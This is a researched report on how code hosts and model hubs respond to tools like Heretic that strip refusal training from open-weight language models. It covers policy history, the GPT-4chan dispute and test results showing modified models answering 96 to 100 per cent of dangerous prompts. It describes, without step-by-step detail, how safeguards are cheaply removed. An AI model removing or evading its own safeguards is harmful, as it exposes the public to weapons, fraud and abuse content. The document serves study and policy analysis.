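# How code hosts, model hubs and AI developers respond when model safeguards are removed

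## What does it mean to remove a model's safeguards, and what has been reported?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a user's request. What it writes depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. NPR's reporters, in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, compare the weights to the knobs and dials on a machine. Large developers usually train a model further before release so that it refuses certain requests, such as those for help with explosives or fraud. Workers judge which requests the model should refuse and how, and the extra training adjusts the weights to reflect those judgements. These trained refusals are the model's safeguards. They have never worked perfectly. Models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones, and users keep finding phrasings that get past the training.

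How much control a developer keeps over a model after release depends on how it is released. People can use a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, only through the developer's app, website or programming interface. The developer can change the model overnight, withdraw it or cut off a customer, and can see who uses it and for what. An open-weight model is a downloadable file. Anyone with enough computing power can run it, alter it and pass it on, and nobody can recall it, as the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes in defining the two terms. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are all open-weight families, though newspapers often call them "open-source".

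Nobody can recall or repair a downloaded copy of a model, because the file sits on somebody else's disk and runs without an internet connection. The developer cannot send a fix to that copy and has no record of what the person asks it. It can publish a better-protected version, but nobody has to install it, and the old file works as before. Closed products also rely on filters outside the model, which check requests and replies on the developer's own computers, but downloading a model's weights does not include such filters. The download does include the model's trained refusals, but these are part of the weights, which the new holder can edit.

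People can now remove those refusals cheaply and without retraining the model. The current technique is usually called abliteration, and uploaders often label the results "abliterated" or "uncensored". Developers have tried training models to resist tampering, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led, rates the effectiveness of these methods against real attackers as uncertain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because released weights spread irreversibly and their safeguards are fairly easy to remove.

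Removing safeguards matters more as the underlying models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones on an index that combines 39 benchmarks. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a September 2026 test in which Anthropic found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, a copy of the model without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

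### The tool, the model and the service

A complaint to a host about the removal of a model's safeguards may concern software, a set of weights or a running service, and different companies control each.

A removal tool is source code that a user runs on an open-weight model to produce an altered copy of it. The tool itself contains no language model. Removal tools are kept on code hosts, mainly GitHub. The author can delete a tool or stop working on it, and GitHub can take down a tool it hosts under its own terms.

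The uploader of the altered copy, or modified model, publishes its weights on a model hub, usually Hugging Face, where other people download them. The uploader can delete the files, and Hugging Face can remove them or restrict access, for example by making users accept conditions first. The company that built the original has no technical control over the copy, but it may have grounds for complaint if its licence includes an acceptable use policy that the uploader has broken. Copies also circulate through registries that Hugging Face does not run, such as Ollama.

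A hosted service runs a modified model on its own or rented computers and sells access, so the customer downloads nothing. The page *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway* advertises one such service to security testers, trust-and-safety teams and government contractors, with no data retention by default. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a 10a Labs survey of who makes, copies and uses modified models, describes another company that commissioned a modified model from a hobbyist producer and charges customers by the volume of text they send. The operator of such a service can refuse a customer or switch the model off, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do. A company that rents computers to the service can also cut it off. GitHub and Hugging Face can remove code or weights that the service has published with them, but they cannot stop the service from running.

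If GitHub deletes a tool for removing safeguards, the models that people have already made with it remain on Hugging Face. Hugging Face can delete those models, but anyone who has the tool and the original weights can make them again.

### Heretic

Most of the reporting in 2026 concerned one tool, Heretic, which the German software developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released on GitHub in November 2025. Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes* quotes the project's description, which says that Heretic "removes censorship (aka 'safety alignment')" from language models without expensive further training. Others had published the underlying technique in 2024, and Heretic automated it. According to 10a Labs, removing safeguards this way had previously required a working knowledge of a model's internals.

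10a Labs found no Heretic-made models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's new modified models. Producers put out about 89 original modified models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Some of that growth might have happened anyway, since the supply of good open-weight models was also growing, but Heretic accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026.

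Interest on GitHub rose too. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, recorded 17,800 stars (public bookmarks) for the repository in April 2026, and DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ araçlarındaki sansürü kaldıran Heretic'in geliştiricisi evinde ölü bulundu* reported more than 43,000 by the end of November. By then Weidmann had archived the project, and he died in the same week.

Weidmann defended the tool to NPR, saying that AI models are tools, like search engines, and that criminal use follows from that. He also objected to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable, which he said "creates a stifling intellectual climate".

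### The Financial Times and Alice investigation

In May 2026 the Financial Times published the results of tests it ran with Alice, a company that checks the safety of AI models for their developers. The Irish Times ran the same text as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The Financial Times used a tool called Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered copy then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to discuss. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to prompts about a chemical attack and payment-card theft, and wrote fiction describing child sexual abuse. Futurism says both models were modified with Heretic, but the Financial Times names the tool only for Llama.

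The Llama result is the more informative of the two because it bears directly on how much skill it takes to remove safeguards. Kawin Ethayarajh, an assistant professor of applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that removal once took a better-informed and more persistent person and is now much easier for an average one. The Llama removal took ten minutes with a free tool, which is fair evidence for his claim. The newspaper did not report any expert check of the quality of the model's answers.

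Alice had not notified Meta, Google or GitHub before it shared its findings. Security researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the maker first, so that the maker can fix it before the public learns of it. Google and Meta could not fix copies already in circulation, so the lack of warning probably made little difference to them. GitHub was better placed to act because it hosted the tool. The article therefore records how the companies responded to a journalist. GitHub defended hosting such code for its educational value, Google called abliteration a known challenge for all open models, and Meta declined to comment. These responses do not show what GitHub would have done with a formal complaint about Heretic.

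Alice had published its own test a month earlier. Orr, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, described applying Heretic to six models and sending them 110 dangerous prompts in six categories, from phishing to biological weapons. The original models consistently refused, while the modified ones answered between 96% and 100% of the prompts. Stronger safety training in the original seemed to make no difference. One model, for example, went from refusing every prompt to answering all of them.

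Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), an academic study, found a smaller difference. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests on average, and 10a Labs gives the study's figure for modified models as 74.1%. Differences in design could account for much of the gap between these results and Alice's. Alice made its own modified copies with one tool and sent them openly criminal requests, whereas Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models that other people had published and included greyer topics such as election disinformation and evading regulation. Both found a large effect, but they measured whether a model answers, which is weak evidence of whether the answer is accurate or goes beyond what a search engine would return.

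On 22 April 2026, NCITE (2026) let members of Congress type requests about violence into modified models, which answered in detail. NCITE is a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. Representative Andy Ogles, who chairs a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, said most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access".

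### How many modified models there are

Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Both figures are his own and cover only his tool. NPR, drawing on NCITE's research, reported over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. That count includes models made with any tool, but only those made with this one technique. Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. His count covers more labels than NPR's, so the difference between them can't be read as growth over a few months. Uploaders also choose their own tags, so a tag-based count misses modified models that have none of these.

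Researchers who searched more widely report larger totals. 10a Labs collected 17,727 candidate repositories published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, used an AI model to sort them, and discarded 30% as false hits. Of the 12,360 that remained, only 3,471 were original modified models. Another 8,164, or about 2.4 per original, were compressed copies that other accounts had repackaged to run on home computers. The rest were either blends of models or harmful training datasets. No human checked the sorting, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li, Liao and colleagues (2025) had identified some 11,000 uncensored models by August 2025, using a classifier they trained on a smaller labelled set. Their search terms included words for sexual content, which probably brought in many models built for erotic fiction. Sokhansanj worked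 from 8,608 repositories at about the same time.

Weidmann's figure is the hardest to reconcile with the others. At 10a Labs' monthly rates, Heretic had produced about 800 originals by early March 2026. Two months later Weidmann, its author, was claiming more than four times as many. Production may have jumped, or he may have been counting repackaged copies as well. With 2.4 copies of each original, 800 originals would become about 2,700 repositories, which would account for most of the difference. This arithmetic is rough, but it shows how much the total depends on whether copies are counted.

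These repository and download counts don't measure harmful uses. A repository may have no users, and a download may come from a researcher, a hobbyist, someone retrying a failed setup, or an account that repackages models in bulk. Download counts can also understate use, since one download can supply a hosted service with thousands of customers or be passed from person to person on a memory stick. Because the models run privately on people's own machines, no developer or host has the records needed to count harmful uses.

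There is legitimate demand for models without safeguards, though nobody has measured it. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that they help with cybersecurity research and with catching bad actors, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE said that police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Evidence of harmful use is mostly anecdotal. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research a bombing, and Alice found a user of a cybercrime forum recommending Heretic to someone who was planning scam calls.

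The closest thing to a measure of use is 10a Labs' search of GitHub for applications built on modified models, which found 1,643. 10a Labs classed 411 of them, a quarter, as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware, and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, and cybersecurity tools made up 16%. The malicious share reflects what developers set out to build and doesn't measure the harm done. It also relies on the same unchecked AI sorting. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The climb began in mid-2025, months before Heretic existed, and 10a Labs links it to the growth of Ollama, which had made modified models easy to install. This suggests that the number of modified models available is a poor guide even to how many people build something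 with them.

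## What do GitHub's rules say about tools that remove safeguards?

GitHub has no rule specifically about software that removes an AI model's safeguards. Whether such a tool may stay on the site depends mainly on two of GitHub's Acceptable Use Policies, which all users must follow. One covers malware and exploits (code that takes advantage of flaws in other software), and the other covers synthetic media and AI tools.

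### The malware and exploits policy

This policy forbids using GitHub "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms". Its examples are delivering malicious programs from GitHub's servers, organising denial-of-service attacks (flooding a server with traffic until it fails) and managing the servers from which attackers control hijacked computers. The ban is narrow because the support must be direct and because GitHub defines technical harms as "overconsumption of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service, or data loss", which are mostly harms to machines. The definition also requires "no implicit or explicit dual-use purpose prior to the abuse occurring", so the ban doesn't cover a tool that had a legitimate use before anyone abused it.

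GitHub allows dual-use content and supports posting content "used for research into vulnerabilities, malware, or exploits" because publishing it "has educational value and provides a net benefit to the security community". The uploader does not have to show that anyone has learned from the code. GitHub also assumes "positive intention and use of these projects", so someone who complains about a dual-use tool would need evidence of an actual attack, beyond the tool's potential for abuse.

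A removal tool changes a file that its user already has and does not break into anyone's computer, so the policy's ban does not cover it. The research permission covers it only by analogy, if one treats the trained refusals as a defence and the tool as an exploit against them. The general permission for dual-use content gives the tool stronger protection.

GitHub reserves the right to restrict dual-use content in "rare cases of very widespread abuse", when attackers are using GitHub to distribute the code in an ongoing attack. It will usually put the content behind a login. It removes content fully only as a last resort, for instance when the code is in a gist, a short snippet that GitHub cannot put behind a login. It promises to contact the owner where possible, keep restrictions temporary where feasible and hear appeals. It also rules out using these restrictions to permanently remove a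 piece of dual-use content, or copies of it, from the site. A tool that removes model safeguards is unlikely to meet the conditions for restriction, because people download it and run it on their own computers, whereas the clause is about malware that fetches its parts from GitHub during an attack.

GitHub advises, but does not require, people who post potentially harmful research to describe the danger in a disclaimer and to give a contact address for complaints, so that outsiders can approach the owner before they report the project. GitHub may be a little stricter in practice. Three members of its staff, Tucker, Coogan and Pace (2024), write in *Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform* that researchers are expected to label security research clearly, because people might otherwise download malware by accident. That is not much of a worry with a tool whose author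 openly advertises what it does.

The last clause makes an exception for npm, the JavaScript package registry. GitHub considers npm a place for installing and running code, "and not for research", so researchers cannot expect the same tolerance there. During the drafting, someone asked whether this would discourage research into dependency confusion, a trick that makes a company's systems install an attacker's public package in place of an internal one. The answer was that GitHub actively removes such packages to protect the people who install them. GitHub's tolerance therefore depends on where people get the code as well as on what it does. The exception would seldom affect a removal tool, since most language-model software is written in Python and GitHub does not run Python's main registry.

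### Where the permission came from

GitHub settled this wording in 2021, after a dispute over code for attacking Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. That March, several hacking groups, including Chinese government hackers, were using four flaws in Exchange to break into servers around the world. An independent researcher, Nguyen Jang, published proof-of-concept code (code that demonstrates an attack) combining two of the flaws. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took it down within hours, according to Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub*. The Hacker News quotes GitHub's explanation that the code concerned "a recently disclosed vulnerability that is being actively exploited".

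CyberScoop reported that Nguyen defended the release by saying it would prompt organisations to act, while some analysts feared it would help more criminals join the attacks. Dave Kennedy, the founder of the security company TrustedSec, said the removal left him speechless, and he began to look at leaving GitHub, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Yanks Exchange Server Exploit Proof Of Concept Code From GitHub*. Tenable, another security company, argued in *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal stopped defenders from analysing the code while attackers kept using the flaws.

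GitHub's existing rule banned "any active malware or exploits", which, read literally, would also have banned well-known tools for testing a company's defences. GitHub clearly had not been enforcing it that way. According to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal*, anyone at the time could upload exploit code, call it security research and expect GitHub's staff to leave it alone.

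On 29 April 2021 GitHub published a draft policy on exploits and malware and invited comments. In *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, its chief security officer, Hanley (2021), distinguished "actively harmful content" from "at-rest code", meaning code that sits in a repository without anyone launching attacks from it. The draft already contained the sentence about educational value. It also banned malware and exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". SecurityWeek reported that most commenters were unhappy with the changes.

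Their objections can still be read in the public discussion that a GitHub employee, vollmera (2021), opened for the draft. Many commenters asked who would decide what counted as harm. One pointed out that an exploit a bank could withstand might ruin a local coffee shop. Another raised mimikatz, a tool that has helped fix how Windows handles passwords and that "basically every attacker" also uses. Under the draft, it could have counted as supporting an active attack every day of the year. Others thought a required security contact would expose anonymous researchers to legal threats. A contributor to GitHub's policy repository defended the tolerant parts of the draft, arguing that takedowns push exploit code into less public places where defenders are less likely to see it.

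Hanley conceded that "harm" was too broad. He wrote that GitHub did not want to "adjudicate intent or solve the question of abuse of dual use projects", and gave the example of a repository created to deliver malware into a particular victim's systems as a violation. GitHub adopted the revised text on 4 June. The main changes listed in GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* include explicit permission for dual-use tools, a definition of technical harms and an appeals process. Several critics welcomed the result, though Tenable still wanted GitHub to delete every provision for restricting dual-use content.

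The permission therefore came out of a 2021 discussion between GitHub and people who defend computer networks, who argued over code that those people need to study to do their jobs. The discussion did not involve AI models. Whether the same reasoning applies to tools that remove model safeguards depends on evidence, and the discussion contains none.

### The synthetic media and AI tools policy

GitHub's first rule on AI tools was about deepfakes. *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) set out a ban on projects for making sexual images of people without their consent, or disinformation, and modelled it on GitHub's malware policy. GitHub wrote there that sharing code always has "some educational value", but it did not treat that value as a complete defence against a ban. The rule took effect in May 2024. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an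 American campaign group, credits its own pressure for the change, based on the timing, in *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*.

In September 2025 a GitHub employee, jessephus (2025), proposed moving the rule out of the misinformation policy and into its own policy, and GitHub adopted the change on 23 October. The proposal described this as a reorganisation of existing provisions, but compared with the 2024 text, the current rule names large language models, adds two forbidden purposes and drops disinformation. GitHub still forbids users from posting misleading content that is likely to harm the public, but a tool for producing such content no longer breaks the AI rule.

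As the rule stands, GitHub bans any project whose purpose is to make certain material with language models or other synthetic media tools. It also bans projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" such a use. The forbidden material is of three kinds:

- sexual material involving minors
- violent extremist propaganda
- sexually explicit media of people without their consent

Other GitHub policies clarify these terms. Its policy on child sexual abuse covers written fantasies and AI-generated content, so the rule applies even to a model that produces only text.

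GitHub judges whether a project breaks the rule "in context", based on its configuration, marketing, documentation, the outside sites it links to and the kind of support its maintainers give. GitHub may also consider any other fact that indicates "a likelihood of furthering" a forbidden use. A moderator could therefore reach different decisions about two repositories with identical code.

The AI rule is stricter than the malware policy. It has no presumption of good intent and no clause on educational value. GitHub can act before an attack happens and does not promise that a restriction will be temporary. But the rule applies only to three kinds of output, while a removal tool usually strips out refusals of every kind.

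### GitHub's reply to the Financial Times

GitHub's AI tools policy had been in force for about seven months when the company answered the Financial Times in May 2026. Its reply, as printed in The Irish Times, relied on the malware policy, and the quoted parts do not mention the AI tools policy. GitHub said it prohibited "content that directly supports unlawful active attacks or malware campaigns" but did not ban "source code which could be used to develop malware or exploits", because such code had educational value and was a net benefit to the security community.

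The malware policy is a strange choice of rule. Heretic produces a model that may write malware on request, but it is not itself code for developing malware, and the policy has little to do with most other things people might ask of such a model. The tests behind the article also found a modified model writing fiction about child sexual abuse, which is one of the purposes the AI rule forbids. GitHub may have said more than the newspaper printed, or the newspaper may have asked mainly about malware.

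The reply also makes the argument from educational value sound broader than the one GitHub adopted in 2021. The policy applies that argument to content "used for research", while the reply applies it to any source code that "could be used" to develop malware, whatever its author intended. The difference probably would not change a decision about Heretic, since the policy permits dual-use content anyway.

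### One tool with two descriptions

Suppose a developer publishes a tool that removes refusals from open-weight models. The README, the page that introduces a repository, explains what the tool does, which models it works on and how to install it, and links only to academic papers. The developer answers questions about bugs.

GitHub's malware policy allows the tool to remain on the site. The tool doesn't attack anything itself, and if a criminal later uses an altered model to write ransomware, it contributes to the attack only indirectly. The tool also had a legitimate use before then.

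None of the factors in the AI rule points to a forbidden purpose. The tool does remove a model's refusals on the subjects of all three forbidden purposes, along with the rest, but if that meant it "supports" them, almost any software for altering models would break the rule. GitHub's staff turned down a similar reading in 2024. In the public comments on the first version of the rule, GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, they said that it would not affect general-purpose image generators, although people use these to make deepfakes. When a commenter asked about uncensored models and techniques for uncensoring them, a member of staff replied that the policy would generally not stop people from sharing such models, or code and documentation for making them, "for research purposes".

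That answer is the clearest sign of how GitHub would treat the neutral version of the tool, though it covers only research purposes and predates the rewrite that added language models to the text. It also appeared in a comment thread and never became part of the rule. Even so, the tool would probably stay up. Heretic is close to the neutral version, since its description mentions removing censorship but none of the three purposes.

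If the developer changes only the README, to recommend the tool for writing a violent extremist group's recruitment material, the malware policy gives the same result as before, because propaganda causes no technical harm. But the AI rule now plainly forbids the project, because its developer promotes one of the three purposes. The project probably also breaks the terrorism policy, which bans code that facilitates extremist activity. That policy has a narrow exception for research, journalism and counter-terrorism. Such content must be kept to a minimum, and GitHub may still remove it if it "could be misused". GitHub's policy on sexual material involving children has no educational exception.

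The code is the same in both versions, so the outcome depends on a paragraph of advertising. GitHub's staff defended this approach in 2024 as a way to limit "tools configured for harm to a mass audience". But a developer with bad intentions can delete the paragraph, leaving moderators to rely on the remaining factors, such as links. In 2024, for example, GitHub asked the developer of a face-swapping project to remove links to a site that distributed non-consensual sexual imagery. The developer protested that the links led only to the site's forum. GitHub's staff said they hoped the project would stay public "with a few modifications" and offered more time. They wanted changes to the project's page, and the developer mentioned no demand to change the code.

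The text does not settle some cases that fall between the two READMEs, mostly because of the words "suggest in any way". A developer might boast that the altered model will answer anything, which includes the forbidden material without singling it out. Or the README might report how many prompts from a safety test the altered model answered, with extremist propaganda among the subjects tested. A careful researcher could publish the same figure as a boastful developer. If a maintainer helps a user get propaganda out of the altered model, the support factor counts against the project. The effect is less clear if another user gives the same help in the project's comments.

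GitHub may enforce its rules more narrowly than they are worded. Tucker and colleagues, writing four months after the first AI rule took effect, explain that GitHub leaves such judgements to human reviewers, who consider whether code may have dual uses or "is designed solely for abusive purposes". A tool can suggest a forbidden use without being designed solely for it, so a moderator applying that test would leave up projects that the AI rule, taken literally, forbids.

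### Harms that neither rule mentions

The Financial Times reported that the modified Gemma model gave answers on a chemical attack, payment-card theft and child sexual abuse. Only the last falls under the AI rule. The malware policy would apply to card theft only if somebody ran the attack from GitHub and "data loss" included theft. Neither rule mentions chemical or biological weapons. The malware policy lists "physical damage" alongside downtime and denial of service, so it would be a stretch to read it as covering poisoning. Both rules also omit fraud, drug-making, encouragement of suicide and, since the rewrite, tools for making disinformation.

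If the developer advertised the removal tool for making poisons, GitHub would have to rely on its general terms, under which it bars content that "is unlawful or promotes unlawful activities" or that incites violence, and keeps "full discretion" over how to respond to a violation. Those terms would be enough to remove the advertised version but would do little against a version whose README promotes nothing unlawful, even though both produce a model that answers the same questions about poisons.

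GitHub's general terms also forbid users to unlawfully share software for bypassing product licence key checks, however its author describes it. A tool that removes a model's safeguards likewise disables a check that the software's maker built in, but GitHub has written no equivalent ban for it.

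## What do Hugging Face's rules say about the modified models themselves?

GitHub's rules cover the tools for removing safeguards, but people mostly upload the resulting models to Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million models of all kinds. Hugging Face's Content Policy has detailed clauses on hacking, child abuse and other harms, but none of its known clauses bans removing a model's safeguards as such. Whether a modified model is allowed therefore depends largely on how the company distinguishes models designed for harm from those that merely no longer refuse requests.

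### The clauses

Hugging Face's current Content Policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks changes to companies' terms, had recorded no later version when it last copied the policy on 21 October 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Content Policy Incorporated into Terms of Service*, the policy is legally part of Hugging Face's Terms of Service, so everyone who uses the site agrees to it.

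ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* reproduces Hugging Face's two clauses on hacking, which forbid content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". The company classes such material as Restricted Content, a category for clear violations of its policy or the law that are "subject to immediate action", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Hugging Face also bans sexual material involving minors, sexual material made without consent, and the publication of other people's private information.

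Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. This clause comes closest to covering modified models, because it depends on what people could do with a model, whatever its maker intended. Publishing a model with its refusals removed raises the risk of both kinds of material. But an uploader could argue that a warning or a login requirement was an "appropriate" step. The clause may also apply only to Australian users. ConductAtlas indexes it as a duty of Australian users, and Hugging Face changed its terms after warnings about harm to young Australians, according to Digital Watch's *Australia moves to curb nudify tools after eSafety action*.

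Hugging Face also reserves the power to moderate kinds of content it has not listed, citing "evolving challenges posed by advancements in Machine Learning" (quoted in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*). Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) are broader and allow the company to remove content "at any time, at our sole discretion, if we have a concern". It could therefore ban all modified models without changing its rules. GitHub has left itself much less discretion by promising to remove dual-use code fully only as a last resort.

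When a user breaks the policy, Hugging Face can disable or remove the content, or suspend or close the account. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* records a milder penalty, in which the company can "unrank" content, presumably making it harder to find. An uploader who disagrees can complain to the company by email or go to a certified out-of-court dispute settlement body. Copyright complaints follow a separate procedure, in which the person who complained has 14 US business days to take legal action if the uploader sends a valid counter-notice. These procedures give uploaders limited protection, since the Terms of Service also let the company end anyone's access "with or without cause" and without notice.

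### Designed for harm, or no longer refusing

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reproduces Hugging Face's full list of restricted content as of August 2023. The list has 18 entries, from hate speech to cryptomining, and none mentions a model's refusals. The closest entry bans proxies "primarily designed to bypass restrictions imposed by the original service provider". This most naturally means software that relays requests to someone else's hosted service, which a modified model does not do.

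Uploaders can therefore argue that removing safeguards doesn't make a model a hacking tool. Stokel-Walker makes the same point about the current policy. Weidmann told him that Heretic "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing else. This is a fair description, because abliteration changes whether a model answers without teaching it anything. A modified copy that writes malware is using knowledge the original already had. The phrase "designed to" fits much better when someone has trained a model on ransomware code to write better ransomware.

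The clause about content that "attempts to" generate malicious code is harder to apply, because a model generates nothing until someone prompts it. If the clause covers any model that will write malware when asked, it bans most modified models and many ordinary ones, since trained refusals often fail. A narrower reading, covering only models that produce malicious code unprompted, would ban almost nothing. Hugging Face evidently doesn't enforce the broad reading, because it hosts thousands of openly labelled modified models.

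The wording has also changed slightly in uploaders' favour. In 2023 Hugging Face banned content that attempted to generate code "designed to disrupt, damage or gain unauthorized access". The word "designed" there described the code a model wrote, but in the current policy it describes the uploaded content itself, which makes the uploader's purpose more important. The separate clause on generating malicious code remains, so the change may have been only editorial.

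One practical objection to relying on purpose is that a hub adds to the risk by making modified models convenient, whatever their makers intended. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering ready-made models to everybody on a mass scale is another matter. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research laid the scientific groundwork for abliteration, said he felt "a bit torn" about the models.

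Hugging Face has its own reason to sympathise with people who want fewer refusals. When its security team investigated a break-in to the company's systems, commercial models refused to process the evidence because it contained attack code, so the team used GLM-5.2, a Chinese laboratory's open-weight model, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. The episode is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but it is weaker support for hosting modified models, because OpenMined doesn't mention anyone removing GLM-5.2's safeguards.

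### How a report works

Anyone can report a model from a menu on its page. Hugging Face's *Moderation* help page lists the reasons a user can choose: an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that does not work, or something else. The user adds a description, and the site posts the complaint as a public discussion on the repository.

On the same page, Hugging Face promises that its moderators will review reports about comments. For reports about repositories, it mentions only the public discussion. Staff read and act on some of these discussions, but Hugging Face does not promise to review a report about a modified model or give a deadline for doing so.

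The public method reflects a choice that Hugging Face explained in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), where it said it wanted users and uploaders to settle conflicts together, with staff "intervening only when necessary". This approach suits complaints about missing documentation or misleading descriptions, which an uploader can fix, but it works badly for modified models because the uploader removed the safeguards on purpose and is unlikely to agree to restore them. A public complaint about a dangerous model also shows other readers that the model works.

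Hugging Face keeps a public record of the takedown requests it receives from governments and companies. Gorwa and Veale counted ten by November 2023 and found gaps in the record. Hugging Face had removed two repositories connected with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, one of which apparently let users make him sing. It published a redacted version of the request about that model and did not publish one for the other. GitHub publishes the full text of the government requests it receives. Hugging Face's record is also a poor guide to removals of modified models, because it need not include those that follow a user's report or the company's own decision.

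### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face faced its first well-known dispute over a harmful language model in June 2022, before it had a content policy. Its terms prohibited only misleading or unlawful content, and allowed the company to remove anything it found concerning.

Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, made GPT-4chan by further training GPT-J, an openly available language model, on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is known for racism and extremism. He connected it to a chatbot that posted more than 30,000 messages on the same board, then published the model on Hugging Face with a video about the experiment.

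In *Decision to Post*, on the model's page, KCramer did not object to Kilcher training and testing such a model, but asked why he had let it post so much unfiltered material. A doctor and safety researcher wrote that the model should not be freely accessible. The doctor wanted researchers to describe their project, register and sign an agreement before getting access to models, as they do for sensitive medical data. Kilcher asked in reply for a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible and other freely available models did not.

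In the discussion, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". He said that, after a lot of internal debate, the company would keep the model up if Kilcher warned clearly about its problems, but would switch off the widget that let visitors try it in a browser. He thought the model could be useful for research because it had beaten GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness, which suggested a flaw in the test, and because it might help people study a kind of text already in other models' training data.

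Users objected that downloads were a greater danger than the widget, because anyone with the file could generate abuse automatically and in bulk. They asked Hugging Face to block downloads until it could control them. The company quickly released a gating feature and applied it to GPT-4chan, then blocked the model altogether soon afterwards.

Hugging Face's staff gave their reasons for blocking the model in *Conditions for availability*, a second discussion on its page, after Kilcher asked how to get it restored. They had weighed open research, the spread of racist and sexist material that hurts people, and cooperation with the developer. They tried cooperation first, but time ran out, and they judged that the harm outweighed the benefit to research. One user objected that "a model is a tool", like a knife. Staff later made the block indefinite because they "couldn't identify a licensing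 / gating mechanism" that would limit the model to research. They also admitted that Kilcher had contacted them weeks before the release and that they should have asked him to wait.

The case is an imperfect precedent for modified models. Kilcher trained hateful material into a model, which is more than removing refusals, and he had already used it on people who did not know they were talking to a machine. But the reason for the block would apply to many other models, because no login form or licence can guarantee that people will use a downloaded file only for research. If Hugging Face required that guarantee today, it would have to remove every modified model on the site.

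In August 2022, Hugging Face published a policy with guidelines for comments, but for models it only invited feedback. A June 2023 rewrite applied one list of restricted content to both. In Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, staff said they would look at a model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. GPT-4chan did badly on all three. But a typical modified model comes from a mainstream developer's release, its uploader may describe it neutrally, and people use it privately on their own computers, so moderators have little to judge it by except the description.

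### The October 2026 removal

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking, as Stokel-Walker reported the following month. The removal shows that the company will sometimes take down a modified model, but it reveals little about when.

The same uploader still had several other models on the site in November, including another version of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards and an "unrestricted" version of a different developer's model. Users could download the GLM-5.3 version after accepting conditions, and the uploader claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. If Hugging Face objected to what the removed model could do, it is unclear why this second GLM-5.3 copy was acceptable, unless the conditions on downloading made the difference.

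Marketing doesn't fully explain the removal either, because other accounts were still advertising models for attacks. One described its altered GLM-5.3 as built for offensive hacking, and its makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers, programs that secretly record what a person types. If those claims are true, the written policy gives a stronger case for removing this model than one that merely answers everything, because it generates malicious code and its makers say they designed it for offence. The makers do have some defence, since security testers also use "offensive" for attacks that a client has authorised.

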